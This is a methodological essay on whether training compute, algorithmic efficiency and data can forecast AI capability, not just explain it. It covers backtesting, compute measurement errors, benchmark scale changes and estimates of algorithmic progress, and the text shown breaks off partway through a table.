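# Explaining AI progress versus forecasting it: how to test compute, algorithmic efficiency and data as predictors

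## Why a good explanation of AI progress can be a poor forecast

Researchers usually explain the improvement of AI systems by what developers put into them: more compute, better methods, and more or better data. Compute has the clearest record. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) estimates that developers of the leading language models have increased the compute used in a training run about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Test results rose over the same years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) merged the results of 38 tests into one capability score per model. Each tenfold increase in training compute went with about the same gain in score, so compute seems to explain the rise.

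A forecaster in late 2026 who wants to know how capable the best models of 2028 will be can't read the answer off the straight line without knowing how much compute those models will use, and nobody knows that yet. At fivefold a year, compute would grow 25-fold in two years. But part of the past growth came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which a longer run is no longer worthwhile. Developers may or may not make up the loss with more chips. If growth falls to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of newly sold AI chips is now growing, compute would rise only about sixfold by 2028. Ho and colleagues give a rough figure for how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same. On that figure, the two paths end 0.23 units apart on their capability scale, or about five months of progress at the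 pace they measured for the best models. Both paths assume the same relation between compute and capability, so the whole gap comes from not knowing the compute.

### Three questions about a driver

People who say that compute drives AI progress may be answering any of three questions:

1. Did compute account for past gains?
2. Does the relation between compute and capability hold in data that nobody used to estimate it?
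3. Can anyone predict how much compute future models will have?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, the price of oil helps explain the price of a flight, and that relation may well hold next year, but a traveller who wants to predict next summer's fares doesn't yet know next summer's oil price. The statistician Galit Shmueli uses this example in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) and gives two solutions. The forecaster can use an earlier, known oil price, or forecast the oil price and put the result into the fare model. With the second method, every error in the oil forecast carries over into the fare forecast.

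A predictor can also be easy to forecast but useless for forecasting the outcome. The textbook chapter *What Can Be Forecast?* notes that the time of tomorrow's sunrise can be forecast very precisely. Knowing it would not help anyone forecast air fares.

Shmueli mainly argues that explanatory power and predictive power are different qualities of a statistical model, and that researchers in many fields wrongly infer one from the other. She uses "explanatory modelling" to mean testing a theory about causes, and "predictive modelling" to mean trying to predict accurate values for new cases. She reports a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, which found that 52 made predictive claims and only seven of those did proper predictive modelling or testing.

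Part of her case is mathematical. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three terms:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the error that no model could remove. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and estimation variance comes from fitting it on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries above all to remove bias. A forecaster wants the smallest total error, and may accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more. Shmueli shows that a model that omits a real cause can therefore predict better than the true model. This happens when the data are noisy, the omitted cause has a small effect, the predictors are highly correlated, or the sample is small.

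At least two of these conditions are familiar in AI. Samples of comparable models are small, and compute has grown while methods have improved, which Ho and colleagues describe as a common obstacle to separating their effects. This overlap is a serious problem for an explanation, but it does much less harm to a forecast as long as the two keep advancing together. A forecaster may therefore do better using one driver than three, even if all three matter.

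Explanation can still help a forecaster. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, not as opposite ends of one scale, and asks researchers to report both. Navigators long used Ptolemaic astronomy, which was wrong but predicted well enough for their purpose. But a sound causal explanation is most useful when conditions change and past patterns no longer hold.

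### The drivers and the outcomes

A driver, or predictor, is a quantity that an analyst uses to explain or forecast AI capability. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is well defined but often kept secret. Costa (2026) audited 62 systems in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a time horizon, an outcome measure described below.

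*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability, given the methods and data of the time. If a new training method matches last year's model with a quarter of the FLOP, efficiency has risen fourfold. Ho and colleagues infer efficiency from the capability that compute doesn't explain, so an error in their estimate of compute's effect also causes an error in their estimate of efficiency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes efficiency gains as difficult to forecast, especially when they come from techniques that companies don't publish.

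*Data* means the quantity and quality of the text, code, images and other material a model learns from. Its effect is hard to separate from that of algorithmic efficiency, because cleaner data also lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Unless someone has measured the data separately, the gain looks like the result of a better algorithm.

Many analysts predict capability from a model's release date instead of from compute, algorithmic efficiency or data. The date doesn't cause progress, but it can stand in for all the drivers because they have all grown over time, and forecasters know future dates in advance. However, dates forecast well only while the drivers keep growing at their usual pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from this problem. Capability on its measure has grown exponentially since 2019,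 along with compute, but it is unclear whether compute will keep growing at that rate through 2030. A forecaster using only dates can't estimate how a compute slowdown would affect capability.

The outcome is the capability measure that the analyst wants to explain or forecast. A *benchmark score* is usually the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a growing collection of benchmarks and gives each model a single number on a common scale, so analysts can compare an early model with a recent one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

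The *time horizon* is a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The researchers then fitted the logarithm of the horizon to release date alone and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its measurements in 2026, estimates that growth has quickened to about tenfold a year, from roughly threefold before 2024.

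### Fit, backtests and forecast error

The usual measure of explanatory value is R squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that a fitted model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

An R² of 1 means that the fitted line passes through every point, and an R² of 0 means that it predicts no better than the average. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) extracted the main factor behind models' benchmark scores and found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505).

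An R² computed on the same data used to fit the model measures in-sample fit, which overstates how well the model predicts new data. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through any set of points. Two quantities that both rise steadily will also show a high R² even if they are unrelated, and nearly every quantity of interest in AI has risen steadily.

A fairer test holds back some of the data. To relate their capability scores to METR's time horizons, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models, chosen at random, validated it on the rest, and reported an R² of 0.85. This is good evidence that the two measures agree, but weaker evidence that the line would hold for future models, because a random split puts recent models in both groups.

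In a backtest, the analyst picks a past date, fits the method only on data available then, and scores its forecasts against what happened next. Ho and colleagues backtested their own trend line using data up to the start of September 2024, a cut-off they deliberately chose as the least favourable. The extended line was slightly too low over the following year, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just after the cut-off. A single cut-off can mislead in either direction, so the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* recommends moving it forward step by step and averaging the errors.

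A common way to average forecast errors is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the mean of the squared errors. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 points have a plain average of 2 but an RMSE of about 2.4, because squaring gives the large miss more weight. An RMSE means little unless it is compared with another forecast's. MathWorks' guide *Time Series Regression VII* compares a model's RMSE with that of a forecast that repeats the last known value. That benchmark is too weak for AI, because capability has risen for years. Trend extrapolation, which extends the outcome's past growth without using any driver, is much harder to beat.

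### What the forecaster may know

Two backtests of the same driver can give very different results, depending on what information the analyst gives the method about the driver after the cut-off.

| Kind of forecast | Driver's values after the forecast date | Main sources of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trend extrapolation | Not used | The outcome's growth speeds up or slows down |
| Conditional forecast | The true values, supplied as if known in advance | The relation between driver and outcome |
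| Unconditional forecast | Forecast from what is known on the date | That relation, and the forecast of the driver |
| Scenario forecast | A stated path, likely or not | That relation; the driver may also take another path |

The chapter *Forecasting with regression* calls conditional forecasts ex post and unconditional forecasts ex ante. A conditional forecast uses the true compute figures, which nobody had at the time, so it is not a real forecast, but it helps diagnose why a method failed. If a method does well with the true figures and badly with forecast ones, the forecast of compute is at fault. If it does badly with both, the relation itself has failed. The comparison is valid only if the analyst fits the relation without any outcomes from the test period.

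Scenario forecasts are easy to mistake for predictions. The two compute paths to 2028 worked out earlier are scenarios, and so are most statements of the form "if compute keeps growing at this rate". An error range around such a forecast leaves out all uncertainty about the compute path, so it is too narrow for a prediction.

*Forecasting with regression* warns that, for an unconditional forecast, the predictors are often harder to forecast than the outcome. The same textbook's introduction, *Forecasting data and methods*, gives this as one reason to prefer a model built only on the outcome's own history. Using lagged values of the predictors partly avoids this problem. Last year's compute is known today, where a developer has disclosed it, and may help to forecast this year's capability, but a forecast several years ahead needs a lag just as long.

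### Why benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve

The choice of outcome matters too, because a benchmark score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Ho and colleagues model it as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a depends on how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, one that matches it scores 50%, and one far above it scores close to 100%. Between the extremes the curve has the shape of a stretched S.

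Suppose capability rises by the same amount every year, adding 2 to a(C − D), which starts at −4. The scores in successive years are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A straight line through the first two years predicts 22% in the third, less than half the true figure. A line through the third and fourth years predicts 126% in the fifth. Both forecasts fail even though capability rises at a constant rate. Real benchmark scores depart from this curve in other ways, since guessing on four-option questions earns 25% and faulty questions can put a perfect score out of reach.

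Fitting an S-curve instead of a line removes much, but not all, of this error. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted such curves to the scores of language models from 11 families, held back the larger-scale models, and predicted their scores. Across a tenfold increase in compute, the predictions missed by 6 percentage points on average. Scores on single tasks were less predictable than averages over many, and forecasts made only from weak models did poorly because the flat early part of the curve gives little indication of where the steep part begins. The forecasts were also conditional on the scale of the held-back models, which the test supplied. The ECI and the time horizon avoid the ceiling of any single benchmark, which makes a straight-line trend more reasonable for them, but the time horizon's growth has recently sped up, so these trends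 can also depart from a straight line.

### The order of the tests

The analyst first measures the driver, since there is little to test if few developers disclose it. The analyst then estimates how much of past progress the driver accounts for, and backtests it using its actual later values. A driver that cannot beat release date even with those values is unlikely to do so when a forecaster must guess them. If the driver does beat release date, the analyst forecasts the driver itself, adds the error of that forecast to the error in the relation between the driver and progress, and compares the total with the error of a simple trend. Finally, the analyst tests how accurate each method is when the driver or the trend changes course.

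## Choosing the drivers and checking that they can be measured

### What counts as training compute

Outside analysts mostly take their compute figures from Epoch AI. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, an estimate usually starts from two published numbers, the parameter count and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

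Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, rarely publish the parameter or token count. Estimators then use indirect evidence, such as the number of chips or the price of the model's output.

The total also depends on which operations count. Epoch AI adds up pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which refines it afterwards. This leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic training text with other models, which for Microsoft's phi-4 equalled about 25% of the pre-training compute. Such counts usually also omit the compute used to train the teacher in distillation, where a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities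 with 3% of the teacher's training compute. It looks far more efficient than models trained from scratch, but much of the difference comes from leaving out the teacher's compute.

Epoch AI's sum also gives every operation the same weight, although some do much more for capability than others. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning, using less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also generates more reasoning before it answers. The two models are at almost the same point on the logarithmic scale that analysts use for compute, so an analyst who fits a line to the scores has to treat the 29-point difference as noise or as better algorithms.

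### Adjusting for over-training

For any amount of compute, some balance between model size and training text gives the lowest loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than this balance calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Such a model is called over-trained, and estimates based on raw compute overstate its capability.

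An analyst can correct for this by asking how much compute a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is A/P^0.35 + B/T^0.35, where P is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens, and A and B are constants. If a developer uses k times the best number of tokens per parameter, then

adjusted compute = raw compute × [(k^0.175 + k^−0.175) / 2]^(−5.7)

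At ten times the best ratio, adjusted compute is about 64% of raw compute, and at a hundred times it is about 19%. If developers over-train more heavily each year, raw compute grows faster than adjusted compute, and a line fitted to raw compute comes out too flat.

The correction requires the parameter count, the token count and the best ratio between them, which changes with the model's design. It is practical for many open-weight models, but for closed models it means basing one guess on another.

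### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. This gave outsiders a rare check on their estimates, which had typically been too high. Kaplan argued that recent gains had come mainly from algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, he expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. The disclosure therefore weakens the case for using the compute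 of one training run as a driver much more than the case for using a company's total compute.

Anthropic's upper limit can't be used to correct the record for individual models, because it applies to a majority of models and Anthropic didn't say which ones. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the limit includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26.

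Nesov's reply also shows how such an overestimate arises. He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming the output of some 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 8-bit arithmetic. He now thinks 25,000 chips and 16-bit arithmetic are more likely. A chip does roughly half as many operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the two changes cut the estimate to about a quarter. He also halved his assumed best ratio of tokens to parameters, from 120 to 60, which would change any correction for over-training. None of these values can be determined from the finished model.

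### What an overestimate does to a forecast

Suppose three models have true training compute of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and scores of 100, 110 and 120. A fourth model will use 10^27 FLOP and score 130. An analyst fits a line to the first three models' scores against their recorded compute and uses it to forecast the fourth model's score.

| Error in the recorded compute | Fitted gain per tenfold increase | Forecast if the next figure continues the error | Forecast from the true 10^27 |
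| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 points | 130 | 130 |
| Every figure fourfold too high | 10 points | 130 | 124 |
| First figure correct, second twofold too high, third fourfold | 7.7 points | 130 | 123 |

A constant overestimate shifts the whole line without changing its slope. If the overestimate grows over time, the slope also falls, because recorded compute grows faster than actual compute. In both cases, a backtest can still look perfect if the later compute figures come from the same estimators and continue the same error. The forecast fails when the compute figures come from a different source, such as a developer's disclosure or a count of chips on order. A scenario forecast has the same weakness, since it normally uses true FLOP.

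Errors that are as often too low as too high also do harm. They flatten the line by a known amount:

fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true log compute across the models and E the variance of the errors. If the models typically differ from their average by a factor of about three, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, the fitted slope is only about 72% of the true one. The damage is greatest when all the models are of similar size, as a set of recent frontier models tends to be.

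### Costa's audit of the public record

An analyst can fit a driver to an outcome only with models for which both are recorded. Costa set out to forecast capability milestones from public data but found too few such models, so the project became an audit. The record covers 62 systems through August 12, 2026.

| Type of system | Compute and METR time horizon | Compute only | Time horizon only | Total |
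| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

Compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. None of the 35 open-weight systems has a time horizon. That leaves seven systems, all from before 2026, for relating compute to time horizon.

One author chose the systems in this sample, partly for the records that a compute analysis would need, so its percentages don't describe AI models in general. The number of usable systems is more informative than their share, because adding a hundred open-weight models with no time horizon would lower the share but leave the number at seven. Developers' private records may be much more complete. An analyst can also enlarge the sample by choosing another outcome, such as the ECI, which draws on public benchmarks that evaluators run on open-weight models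 as well as closed ones. That wouldn't supply the missing compute figures for the closed models.

Developers choose what to publish and have commercial reasons to withhold what would help a rival, so the gaps aren't random. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Facts about the most effective methods are likely to be among the first withheld.

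Missing compute figures can bias the slope because disclosure depends on the developer and the date as well as on compute, and both affect how much capability a given amount of compute produces. The damage would be small if disclosure depended only on compute and one line described all models. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and unpublished methods give closed models another 5. If the record holds only open models at 10^24 FLOP, which score 100, and closed models at 10^26, which score 125, the fitted line rises 12.5 points per tenfold increase, and a fifth of that rise comes from the methods. The slope can also be too low. If newer training methods get more out of each operation, a line fitted to the seven older systems will be too flat for the models of 2026.

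Estimating missing compute from a model's release date and the usual growth rate turns compute into a copy of the date, so one can't be tested against the other. Comparing a fit of compute on seven systems with a fit of release date on all 26 that have a time horizon is also a mistake, because both predictors have to be tested on the same models.

### Whether the outcome keeps its scale

Benchmark designers revise their tests, and a slope fitted on one version may not hold on the next. Costa checked this with seven systems that METR had measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between the versions was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any single system kept the slope between 1.126 and 1.275. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every result by the same factor. At 1.2, a model that is one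 doubling ahead on the old version is about 1.2 doublings ahead on the new one, so if an analyst joins the two series without a correction, progress will seem to speed up when the version changes.

The second comparison used six systems tested on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope depended on how Costa expressed the scores. It was 1.312 for plain percentages, 1.984 for their logarithms and 0.976 for log-odds, the scale that matches the S-curve. So the two tests may share a scale in log-odds, but six systems are too few to establish this. The comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 1 only if the difference was about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 common systems for this pair and 31 for METR's. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning than MMLU, so a slope near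 1 would not prove that they measure the same thing.

More revisions are likely. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The public record also depends heavily on METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so a flaw in the tasks would affect them all.

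### Inference compute

Models also use compute when they work on a task. This inference compute, usually measured in tokens, can be a driver, but it is primarily a condition of the measurement, because evaluators have to decide how much to allow. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran AI agents on several benchmarks with a range of token budgets. About 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

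The token budget affected both the level and the trend of AISI's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times in five. For frontier models, this horizon was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a rise from two to 14 hours would take about 13 months. Among models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

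A low token limit holds back the newest models most, because tasks that take a person longer also take an agent more tokens, and only the best models had a chance of finishing the longest ones. For example, no model completed a simulated attack on a computer network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. If evaluators keep the limit fixed, they understate recent progress and underestimate the slopes for both training compute and release date. If they raise it over the years without recording the change, some of the gain from the extra tokens will be mistaken for progress in the models.

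The best record is a curve for each model, showing its score at several inference compute budgets. An analyst can then compare models at one stated budget, or treat the budget as a separate driver. Treating it as a driver takes more than a single added term for inference compute, because newer models gain more from the same extra tokens. The effect also varies by field. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

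### Quantity and quality of data

The simplest measure of data is the number of training tokens, which analysts can often find for open-weight models. It overlaps with compute because tokens are a factor in the compute formula. A regression that includes the logarithms of compute, parameters and tokens has no unique solution, since any two of them determine the third. An analyst can instead use compute and the ratio of tokens to parameters, which separates the amount of compute from how the developer divided it between parameters and tokens. A token count also doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text.

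Data quality has no natural unit. The most direct test is to train the same model on two datasets and compare the results, but developers seldom publish such tests for the data in their leading models. Synthetic data makes quality even harder to measure. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K2's developers used AI models to generate entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking criteria. A token count is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from these environments. Forecasts of data supply mostly concern the quantity of text, so even with an accurate one, a forecaster would still have to guess its quality.

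### The circularity in algorithmic efficiency

Analysts usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as a remainder, the capability that compute doesn't explain. As a description of the past this is reasonable. In a conditional backtest, where the analyst supplies the driver's later values, it guarantees success:

efficiency = score − b × log(compute)

forecast = b × log(compute) + efficiency = score

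The forecast equals the true score whatever the value of b, the points gained per tenfold increase in compute, because the later efficiency figure is calculated from the later score. If a model scores 130, 30 points above a reference model with a hundredth of its compute, a b of 10 attributes 20 of those points to compute and 10 to efficiency. A b of 2 attributes 4 to compute and 26 to efficiency. Both values give a forecast of 130, so the backtest can't show which is right.

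An analyst may replace the efficiency figure for each model with one yearly growth rate, which makes the problem harder to see. If the rate is estimated from a period that includes the test years, the input still contains some information about the results being predicted. A rate estimated only from data before the cut-off is fair, but a constant yearly gain is just a trend over time, so using it amounts to adding release date to the compute model.

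An independent measure of algorithmic efficiency cannot be derived from the scores the analyst wants to forecast. Controlled training experiments come closest to providing one. Researchers train models with an older and a newer method on the same data, at several sizes, and compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. But the gain from a method may depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Small experiments would then miss most of the gain, and only the leading developers can afford large ones. Davidson guesses that these companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish data on it.

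Pre-training loss is another candidate. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves in late 2026, and a developer knows the loss before post-training begins. Combined with the compute used, it would measure pre-training efficiency without benchmark scores. But it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. In the figures that 机器之心 gives from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared directly.

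A third approach measures what goes into research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research compute grew at the same rate and labour stayed constant, the formula implies that progress would become about 1.9 times as fast each year. Total spending also pays for serving customers, so an analyst needs to know how much goes to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and publishing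 this breakdown regularly could provide that figure.

Labour is harder to measure now that AI does part of the work. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, while Tadepalli puts the share at less than half after allowing for the growth in research compute. The test also becomes circular again if an analyst fits the exponents to capability scores from the test period. Even so, research inputs look like the better choice for forecasting, because a company can record them before the resulting models exist. Controlled experiments are better suited to explaining past gains.

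### A checklist before any test

A larger sample won't help if a driver fails the first two of these questions. If it fails the others, a limited test may still be possible, for example on open-weight models only.

1. Does one definition apply to every model, including the treatment of post-training, synthetic data and distillation?
2. Did someone obtain the driver's values without using the outcome? Algorithmic efficiency calculated as a remainder fails here.
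3. How many models have both the driver and the outcome on record, and can the analyst test release date on exactly the same ones?
4. Which developers withhold the figure, and does the result survive if the analyst fills the gaps with high values and then with low ones?
5. How large are the errors likely to be, in which direction do they run, and have they grown over time?
6. Do the outcome scores come from one version of the benchmark and one stated token budget? If not, have enough models taken both versions to link them?
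7. Does the record preserve each estimate as it stood on the forecast date? A conditional backtest may use compute figures that Epoch AI has since revised, but an unconditional one needs those that a forecaster could have looked up on the day.

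## Estimating how much of past progress each driver explains

When both compute and capability are on record for enough models, the obvious way to find compute's contribution is to regress capability on compute and release date together:

capability = k × log(compute) + b × year

The coefficient k is the rise in capability with compute among models of the same date, and b is the yearly rise at constant compute, which analysts credit to better algorithms and data. The logarithm is natural, so a fivefold increase in compute adds 1.61 to the log of compute.

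### Why compute and date are hard to tell apart

Newer models have used both more compute and better methods. Suppose compute grows exactly fivefold a year and capability rises by 0.55 units a year. Let k be the capability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute, and b the yearly gain from better methods. Then every pair of values with 1.61k + b = 0.55 fits the data equally well. If k is 0.1, compute contributes 0.16 units of the yearly gain, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 49-fold each year. If k is 0.3, compute contributes 0.48 units, and the requirement falls only 1.25-fold. More models on the same trend would not help to choose between these two explanations.

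Real models use more or less compute than the trend predicts for their date, and a regression can estimate k only from these differences. The stronger the correlation r between log compute and date, the less of this variation there is. The correlation multiplies the standard error of k by 1/√(1 − r²), which is 2.3 when r is 0.9 and about 7 when r is 0.99.

### The 2024 estimate from text prediction

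The best-known early attempt measured capability by how well models predict text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 400 models on passages from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. About 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had all the information they needed. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and its training text, and added algorithmic progress to it:

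loss = A / (N × e^(n × years))^α + B / (D × e^(d × years))^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The rates n and d treat each year's improvement in methods as equivalent to increasing N and D, respectively, by a constant percentage. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed to reach a given loss falls at the rate n + d. The central estimate was that this compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every 8.4 months is a gain of nearly threefold a year.

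At that rate, efficiency would have improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while compute itself grew roughly a millionfold. Nobody has observed that efficiency gain directly, because nobody trained early models at anything like modern scale. Ho and colleagues divided the improvement in text prediction using Shapley values, which average what a factor adds over every possible order of adding the factors. They attributed 60–95% to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to algorithms. The share varied with the pair of models compared. Better efficiency accounted for about 41% of the gain between a recurrent network from 2012 and another from 2016, but only about 7% between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

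The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and tested each version's predictions on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version predicted well, with an R² of about 0.91 on these models. But this does little to show how much each driver contributed, because compute and date were related in much the same way in the left-out models as in the others. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gave a range of 1.5 to 17.6 months for the halving time.

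The regression also treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, which is untrue. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers also choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates algorithmic progress if developers with good algorithms need less data and so use less.

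Whitfill simulated the problem using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper and a true progress rate of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the hidden quality of the algorithms had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

There is little evidence on the actual direction. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm constant, give an exponent β of around 0.37, whereas the 2024 regression gave about 0.04. Because β is in the denominator of the estimated rate, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the 2024 paper overstated progress by a factor of about nine. Dividing the logarithm of a threefold yearly gain by nine would leave a gain of only about 13% a year. But the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its sample.

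### Holding the recipe constant

The *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025, which Anson Ho also led, tries to get around both problems by estimating k where the algorithms don't change. It measures capability on the scale described earlier, which was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The fit uses neither compute nor date, so it doesn't assume that capability is related to either one.

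Ho and colleagues then write each model's capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute and b the quality of the model's algorithms and data. They estimate the two unknowns in turn. Meta released its open-weight Llama models in families, and within a family the models differ in size but share a training recipe. If b is the same for the whole family, the slope of capability against log compute is k. Three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168.

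Given k, b for any other model is its capability minus k log F. Among the leading models at each date, excluding those distilled from larger ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since k is 0.168, log F can fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year without changing capability. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

The sixfold figure is a central estimate with a very wide range. Llama and Llama 2 imply yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Together, the 95% intervals for the three families span yearly gains from a factor of 1 (no improvement) to 50. The range is so wide because k is in the denominator of an exponent, so a modest change in k has a large effect on the estimate. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 has such a low k. They suspect something is wrong with it but found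 no good reason to exclude it.

They also tried other methods on the same capability scores:

| Method | Yearly efficiency gain | Range | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k from Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Only three families, all from one developer |
| k from all models together, ignoring date | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 | Credits compute with the effect of better methods |
| Regression on compute and date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 | Compute and date rose together |
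| Comparing models of similar capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | Few models in each comparison |

The estimate is about threefold when the regression omits date and about twentyfold when it includes date. The interval of 7 to 40 for the regression with date covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for the kind of selection that Whitfill describes. That selection can't occur within a Llama family because every member has the same algorithms. However, the method then applies Meta's k to models from OpenAI, Google and others, whose training recipes may respond differently to compute.

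In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later review from Epoch AI, Ho accepts that Whitfill's objection may seriously undermine the 2024 estimate. His best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

### The split for each family

We can use the same figures to calculate how much of the yearly rise in capability came from compute. Compute adds k times the growth of log F, and better algorithms and data add the growth of b. Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which adds 1.50 to log F. That rate is slightly below Epoch AI's fivefold estimate but within its 90% interval of four to six.

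| Family used for k | k | From compute | From growth of b | Total per year | Compute's share | Share if compute grows fivefold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 54% | 55% |
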